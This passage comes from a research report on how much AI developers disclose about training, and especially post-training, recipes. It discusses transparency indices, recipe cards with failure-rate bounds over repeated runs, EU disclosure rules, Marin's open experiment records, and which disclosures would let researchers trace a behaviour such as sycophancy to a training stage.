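These gaps severely limit what researchers can adjust for. None of the 41 releases met the standards for both language mix and subject mix. Two open-weight releases met the standard for language mix, and three fully open releases met the standard for subject mix. A regression that took both features from documentation meeting these standards would have no models to include, which helps explain why Liu and colleagues had to estimate the data mix from the models' own output.

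Researchers can work out the missing facts themselves for fully open models. For example, anyone with the training data can use software to identify the language of each document. Researchers can also estimate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. Ettinger and colleagues give both for Olmo 3, although the model lost the point for compute. A score of zero on an indicator means only that the documentation did not meet the whole requirement.

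(A language model, GPT-5.6, proposed the initial scores. Both researchers then checked every one, but the second worked from the existing records instead of scoring the releases afresh, so some errors may have survived.)

### Counting what is public about post-training

Islam and Zaman deliberately excluded post-training, but a few indicators in the transparency index cover it. Seven of the 13 companies listed the capabilities they had aimed for in post-training, and eight listed the safety measures they had added at that stage. Causal comparisons require details of what a developer did, but these lists describe what it wanted to achieve.

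Two other projects rate post-training data separately from pretraining data. The European Open Source AI Index has one rating for the base model's data and another for the finished model's data. Blankvoort (2026) notes in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide to these ratings, that developers often publish their fine-tuning data while keeping their pretraining data private. This helps anyone comparing post-training recipes on a shared base model.

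Blankvoort distinguishes four things that a developer can disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. The index accepts any one of them, but they are far from equivalent for a causal study. A list of sources might reveal that a model was trained on outputs from another company's assistant, but researchers need the data itself to retrain the model with a particular source removed. Blankvoort also warns that some developers start from an already fine-tuned model and don't disclose all of the earlier fine-tuning. A model described as "base plus our public SFT data" may then include an undocumented treatment.

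Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores access to pretraining data and post-training data separately, each from 0 to 3. Several Olmo, Apertus and K2 models get full marks for both. The overall score uses the average of the two, so a model with public pretraining data and secret post-training data can score the same as a model with the reverse. The separate scores are therefore more useful to researchers studying post-training.

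Both projects are a reasonable way to find models worth studying. But their ratings are too coarse to show how many developers have published the details that define a post-training treatment, such as the reward, the number of steps or the rule for choosing the final checkpoint.

### What a detailed report makes possible

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on a post-training recipe, describes a reinforcement learning stage that the developers call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). An existing open reward model supplied every reward, and the developers took only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset that also contains responses and preference labels. Without these details, a reader might assume from the name that people had rated the model's responses.

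| Part of the recipe | What the developers report | What researchers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those in HH-RLHF | Repeat the stage with the same prompts |
| Reward | The score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with a penalty that grows with length | Check which behaviours the reward favours |
| Released checkpoint | Iteration 29 of the run | Stop a rerun at the same point |
| Rejected prompts | HelpSteer3, instruction-following and agentic prompts | See how early results shaped the recipe |

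The identity of the reward model is especially useful if that model is public, because researchers can then run it themselves. If the finished model turned out to be sycophantic, for example, they could write pairs of responses that differ only in whether they give in to the user, and check which ones the reward model scores higher. If it scored the sycophantic responses higher, they would have a plausible cause to test by retraining. If it didn't, they could look first at other stages.

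Knowing which prompts the developers rejected also helps in interpreting the stage's effect. When they tried HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They chose a dataset that avoided this, so the stage's effect on those two abilities is probably better than the same algorithm would produce with randomly chosen prompts.

The published training curves come only from the run that produced the released model, so researchers would still need further runs and the checkpoint from just before this stage to estimate the stage's effect.

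Researchers who compare the base and instruct versions of Llama 4 can't say precisely what treatment produced the differences they find.

### Why companies withhold recipes

Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training recipes secret. Anthropic's entry in the transparency index describes the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Google argued that competitors could work out its approach if it published compute and parameter counts alongside the architecture and a summary of the data. Researchers need the same facts to separate the effects of scale, architecture and data. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

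IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about building its model, so a company can evidently disclose this much and stay in business. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. A company that has spent far more on a leading model probably has more to lose by disclosing the recipe.

### What European law adds

According to Wan and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Office has written a template for it. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026.

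Such summaries could help researchers identify differences in data between model families. They are less useful for explaining the difference between a base model and its instruct version. For that, a summary would have to show which data the developer used at each stage, and it would still omit the rewards, algorithms and settings.

Developers can meet their wider obligations under the Act by following a Code of Practice, which involves documenting their models. The Code encourages them to consider publishing this documentation but does not require it. When Wan and colleagues wrote, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole Code and xAI had signed part of it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed, but they must still publish a data summary if they offer their models in the EU.

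The eight signatories scored 11 points higher in the index than the other five companies, but that gap should not be credited to the Code, which appeared after scoring had begun. Without IBM, the gap also shrinks to 4 points. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Code, think it had not yet affected the scores. They expect the compulsory data summaries to raise scores in later editions, partly because they designed the index's data indicators to match the EU template.

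## What would developers need to publish about post-training?

How much a developer needs to publish depends on the question. To measure how often a model gives in to a user's wrong objection, researchers need only stable access to the model. To find out which part of post-training caused this, they need to know what the training rewarded and probably how many runs the developer discarded.

### What closed and open-weight models are good for

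Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with drawing scientific conclusions from closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface.

The *versioning problem* is that one name refers to different systems at different times. Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

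The *credit assignment problem* is their name for the difficulty of attributing a product's behaviour to the language model inside it.

The *information restriction problem* arises when a company shows users only a model's text, because many tests need its probabilities. To test a model's grammar, for example, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. Asking the model which sentence is correct is a different task, and it may favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

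Michaelov and colleagues then work out which research goals each kind of model can serve:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's behaviour | Only if versions are stable | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if credit assignment is also solved | Yes |
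| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal activity | No | Sometimes |

With open weights, researchers can keep a fixed copy of a model and run it without the rest of the product. But they still can't separate the effects of different parts of its training, so the "yes" for explaining behaviour from outputs is too generous when the explanation is about training. Under the paper's own stricter checklist, anyone who attributes a behaviour to a design feature, such as the training data, should have enough information about the model's design to rule out a confounder.

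The checklist has three questions for authors and reviewers. Do the main claims depend on a model's behaviour generalising? Is each system clearly identified, stable and available for others to test? Is there enough information about the model to support the claims? Suppose a paper claims that post-training made Llama 4 more sycophantic. This claim depends on the behaviour generalising. The paper can meet the second requirement by linking to the weights and giving the download date, but it can't meet the third, because Meta has not described the post-training in enough detail.

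Open-weight models can also have a versioning problem when the developer's paper describes a different release from the weights. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested version 0.3 of Mistral 7B Instruct and noted that the Mistral paper describes version 0.1. Researchers who took the recipe from that paper could attribute the newer model's behaviour to the wrong training. Naboulsi guarded against silent updates by recording the exact commit (an identifier for a saved state of the files) for all 12 checkpoints in the main citation study.

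### How often does a recipe fail?

A fixed copy of a model is still the result of a single run. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose that developers publish a *recipe card*, which states how often training with a recipe produces a model that isn't good enough. (Their definition of a recipe leaves out the random seed, so that one recipe can have many runs.)

They first checked what developers report now. In October 2026, they examined the top 100 of the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and a random 200 of the rest. Of these 300 models, 296 had a *model card*, the page on which a developer describes a model. Only three cards, all in the random sample, gave results from more than one training run, and no card reported how often runs failed. Over half of the cards in the random sample listed a seed,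 usually 42, the default in a popular training library.

Choi and colleagues then measured failure rates themselves. They fine-tuned nine models of 110 million to 14.8 billion parameters to judge whether an answer to a question was made up. Training each model on four different amounts of data gave 36 recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times, or 2,124 runs in total, and counted a run as a failure if its accuracy, averaged over true and made-up answers, was below 0.70 (guessing would score 0.50).

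One recipe, based on the model RoBERTa-large, averaged 0.884, but almost none of its runs scored close to that. Most scored about 0.97, while 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores near chance. Across the grid, 27 recipes averaged above 0.70, and 15 of those failed in more than 10% of their runs.

### What 59 successful runs can show

A *failure-rate claim* has the form

p = P(S < b) ≤ t

where S is the score of a new run, b is the lowest acceptable score (the bar), p is the probability of missing it, and t is the highest failure rate that the user will tolerate.

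Nobody can observe p directly. If k of N runs fail, Choi and colleagues calculate an upper bound, U, which is the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures would still happen with probability δ. When no run fails, this gives

(1 − U)ᴺ = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/N)

For 59 successful runs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), U is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or about 0.0495. If the recipe failed 4.95% of the time, 59 straight successes would happen only one time in 20. Five straight successes give a bound of 45%, so they are weak evidence that the recipe rarely fails.

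The claim counts as established if U is no higher than t. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues used 90% confidence and a tolerance of 10%, which allows up to two failures in 59 runs. Nine of the 36 recipes passed. A recipe with three failures did not pass. Only 5% of its runs had failed, but its bound was 11%. "Not established" therefore doesn't mean that a recipe is bad, and more runs might settle the question.

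Developers must set the threshold, the tolerance and the number of runs in advance, so that they can't choose a standard that makes their results look good after seeing them. They must also count every run, publish every score, and name who chose the standard and who accepted the risk.

The results on a card apply only to the recipe it describes. BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on the original task, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue data. Changing the fine-tuning settings cut Mistral 7B's failure rate from 21% to 2%.

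### From classifiers to assistants

Nearly all of these experiments trained classifiers for one narrow task. A small experiment trained two models to write short answers, but none of the runs produced a general assistant or used DPO or reinforcement learning. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an assistant's post-training goes wrong.

The method could still apply to assistants, but the bar would have to cover behaviour as well as accuracy. In the cross-tuning experiment, the three OLMo models that differed widely in status-quo bias would all clear a bar set on MMLU. A developer worried about sycophancy could instead count a run as a failure if the model abandons more than 30% of its correct answers when a user objects.

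A failure rate also doesn't measure a treatment effect. Suppose one recipe produces models that give up 10% of their right answers and another produces models that give up 28%. With a bar of 30%, both recipes could have no failures in 59 runs each, and their cards would show the same bound. The list of individual scores is the most useful part of the card for comparing recipes, because readers can use it to estimate the average effect and the run-to-run variation.

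Fifty-nine runs took under seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3 14B. Fine-tuning an assistant is much slower. Each OLMo run in the cross-tuning experiment took five days, and at that rate 59 runs would occupy a four-GPU machine for almost ten months. It is more realistic to ask developers of assistants to do a few runs and publish every score, even though so few runs couldn't establish a low failure rate.

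### Which disclosure answers which question

No single source covers everything a causal study of post-training needs. The last column of the table shows which items are published proposals and which are inferences from evidence in earlier studies.

| What to publish | Question it helps to answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint after each stage | Did the change appear in SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning? | Proposed by Michaelov and colleagues |
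| Data mix, with sources | Did the recipes also differ in their data? | Proposed by Michaelov and colleagues; König and colleagues explain the need |
| Teacher models, and which data they wrote | Did the behaviour come from another model? | The transparency index asks for the names; the rest is an inference |
| Definition of the reward | Did training favour the behaviour? | Inference from the Rufus-Air report |
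| Prompt templates used in training and testing | Is the difference due to the weights or the format? | Inference from Maczan's experiment |
| Seeds, with the score of every run | Is the difference larger than chance variation? | Proposed by Choi and colleagues |
| Discarded runs | Is the released model typical of its recipe? | Proposed by Choi and colleagues |
| Rule for choosing the released model | Which scores did selection push up? | Inference, extending the recipe card |
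| Internal ablations (runs with one part removed or changed) | How much did that part contribute? | Inference; Marin already does this |

A hypothetical example shows how these disclosures work together. A base model abandons 20% of its correct answers when users object, and its instruct version abandons 45%. The developer releases the SFT checkpoint, which abandons 41%, so most of the change had appeared by the end of SFT. According to the developer's list of data sources, another company's assistant wrote half of the SFT responses. That assistant is known to be sycophantic, so its responses may have caused the increase, but this evidence doesn't prove that they did.

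The developer then publishes an ablation in which people rewrote those responses, and the result falls from 41% to 26%. Three runs of each recipe give 39%, 41% and 43% with the assistant's responses and 24%, 26% and 28% without them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant's responses therefore account for about 15 of the 21 points that SFT added. Without the ablation, researchers could plausibly attribute some of the increase to the teacher, but they couldn't estimate how much.

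Publishing only the seed is less useful than it sounds. Choi and colleagues point out that the same seed can give a different model on other hardware or with another version of the software. Researchers can already download the original model, but they lack the scores from other seeds.

How developers choose which model to release matters because they often pick the best of several runs. The Tülu team published the scores of all three seeds for its 70B SFT model, so readers can see that the released one scored 1.1 points above the mean of the three. If another developer released a typical run of an equally good recipe, its model would look about a point worse.

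Publishing code doesn't reveal this kind of selection. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that final code lets others repeat one analysis but doesn't show which prompts, models and settings the researchers tried before choosing it. Post-training code has the same limitation, so a list of discarded runs is useful even when the whole final recipe is public.

### Marin's public record

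The Marin project already publishes much of this. It began at Stanford University in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now does most of the development. According to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on a different open project, Marin's idea of openness includes the team's discussions, the sources of all its training data and the results of failed experiments. Each experiment has a public page on GitHub. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* include many null results. For example, the team found no major improvement over a control when it added specially formatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv or Stack Exchange late in pretraining.

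Without such a record, an outsider could misinterpret the results of Marin 32B, a base model. Marin's retrospective reports that the model scored 54.7% on GSM8K after the first version of its final training phase, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. Someone who saw only the scores might have blamed the architecture or a lack of mathematics data.

The team found that GSM8K test questions had leaked into the training data through an old cached file. Leaked questions normally raise a score, but these were in a different format from the standard test, which marks calculations with special tags. The model did much worse when the tags were present. (It also did badly on another mathematics test with no known leak, so the leak may not be the whole explanation.)

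The team discarded this version, returned to the checkpoint from before the final phase and trained again. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1%, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3% to 42.7%. Earlier training can't explain these gains, because both versions started from the same weights. But the team had changed how it shuffled the data, replaced some of the mathematics data and added Python code partway through. Readers can see that each of these changes could have contributed, and they have the materials to test them separately.

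Marin also publishes the small experiments behind its large models. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes just over 1,000 small training runs that the team used to choose a data mix, and the results are public. Because the team set the mixes itself, release date can't confound comparisons between them as it does with public families, although the results may not hold for larger models. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) sets out the experiments and judgement calls behind the architecture of Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters and finished pretraining in November 2026.

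The team also registers some predictions in advance. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that an earlier model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its predicted loss.

Most of this record concerns pretraining. Marin's post-training work is newer. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) announced a post-trained model called Snowball in late October. Feuer says everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and Discord. That is more than almost any other developer offers, but researchers would find a single document easier to use.

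The record also has gaps. Marin's *Tootsie 8B dessert v1 ("zircon-badger")*, a log of one stage of an earlier model, notes that the team used too much of one dataset and accidentally left out much of another. Some of the log's panels belong to a private project, so outsiders can't see them.

### Objections from developers

Developers probably keep recipes secret mainly because of competition, which also makes them especially reluctant to publish a list of failed runs. Choi and colleagues note that developers gain little from publishing figures that make their own recipes look worse, and expect recipe cards to spread only if sites like Hugging Face add them to the standard template, or if buyers and regulators demand them.

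Marin's example doesn't fully answer this objection. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, so Marin has less of a lead to protect than a leading company does.

A company could protect more of its recipe by publishing the results of ablations without the data. It might report, for instance, that removing one type of preference pair lowered sycophancy from 31% to 24%, along with the number of runs, the size of the model and the score of each run. Competitors would learn that this type of data matters but would not get the data. Outsiders would have to trust the company's figures, and the company could publish only the ablations that made it look good. It could reduce the risk of selective reporting by committing, before the runs, to report every ablation on a given behaviour.

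Privacy and licensing can prevent developers from releasing the data itself. Post-training data may include users' conversations, and Feuer says some AI companies buy closed datasets for reinforcement learning because little good data is public. Marin mostly avoids the problem in pretraining by using open datasets. Other developers could publish statistics about their data instead of the text, such as how often the preferred response in their DPO data agrees with a user's mistake.

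If the data can't leave an organisation, an auditor could also rerun the training where the data is, as Choi and colleagues suggest. The auditor needn't repeat every run. If a card says that at most 5% of runs fail and the auditor sees three failures in five runs, the card is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, at most about one in 860 audits would see that many failures. But an auditor can't confirm that the developer counted every past run.

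Publishing a detailed recipe for improving a dangerous ability could help people build harmful systems, and some research groups have withheld findings for this reason. The number of discarded runs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint seem much harder to misuse.

Developers could let only vetted researchers query sensitive checkpoints. A researcher might submit 500 questions about sycophancy, and the developer would run them on its unreleased SFT and DPO checkpoints and return the answers. The researcher could then locate the stage where the behaviour changed without receiving the weights or the data. This extends Choi and colleagues' idea of audits to assistants. The main weakness is that the developer would decide who gets access, and other researchers might not be able to check the result.

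Finally, the cost of disclosure varies widely. New ablations and repeated runs of a large model are expensive, and even Marin depends on donated computing. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang with providing the computing for its largest model. Keeping records is much cheaper. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a system that logs the settings, code versions, datasets and results of every experiment, and reports that only one person looked after the run on most days. A developer that has already saved its checkpoints and logged its runs could publish the template, the reward, the selection rule and a list of discarded runs without training anything new.
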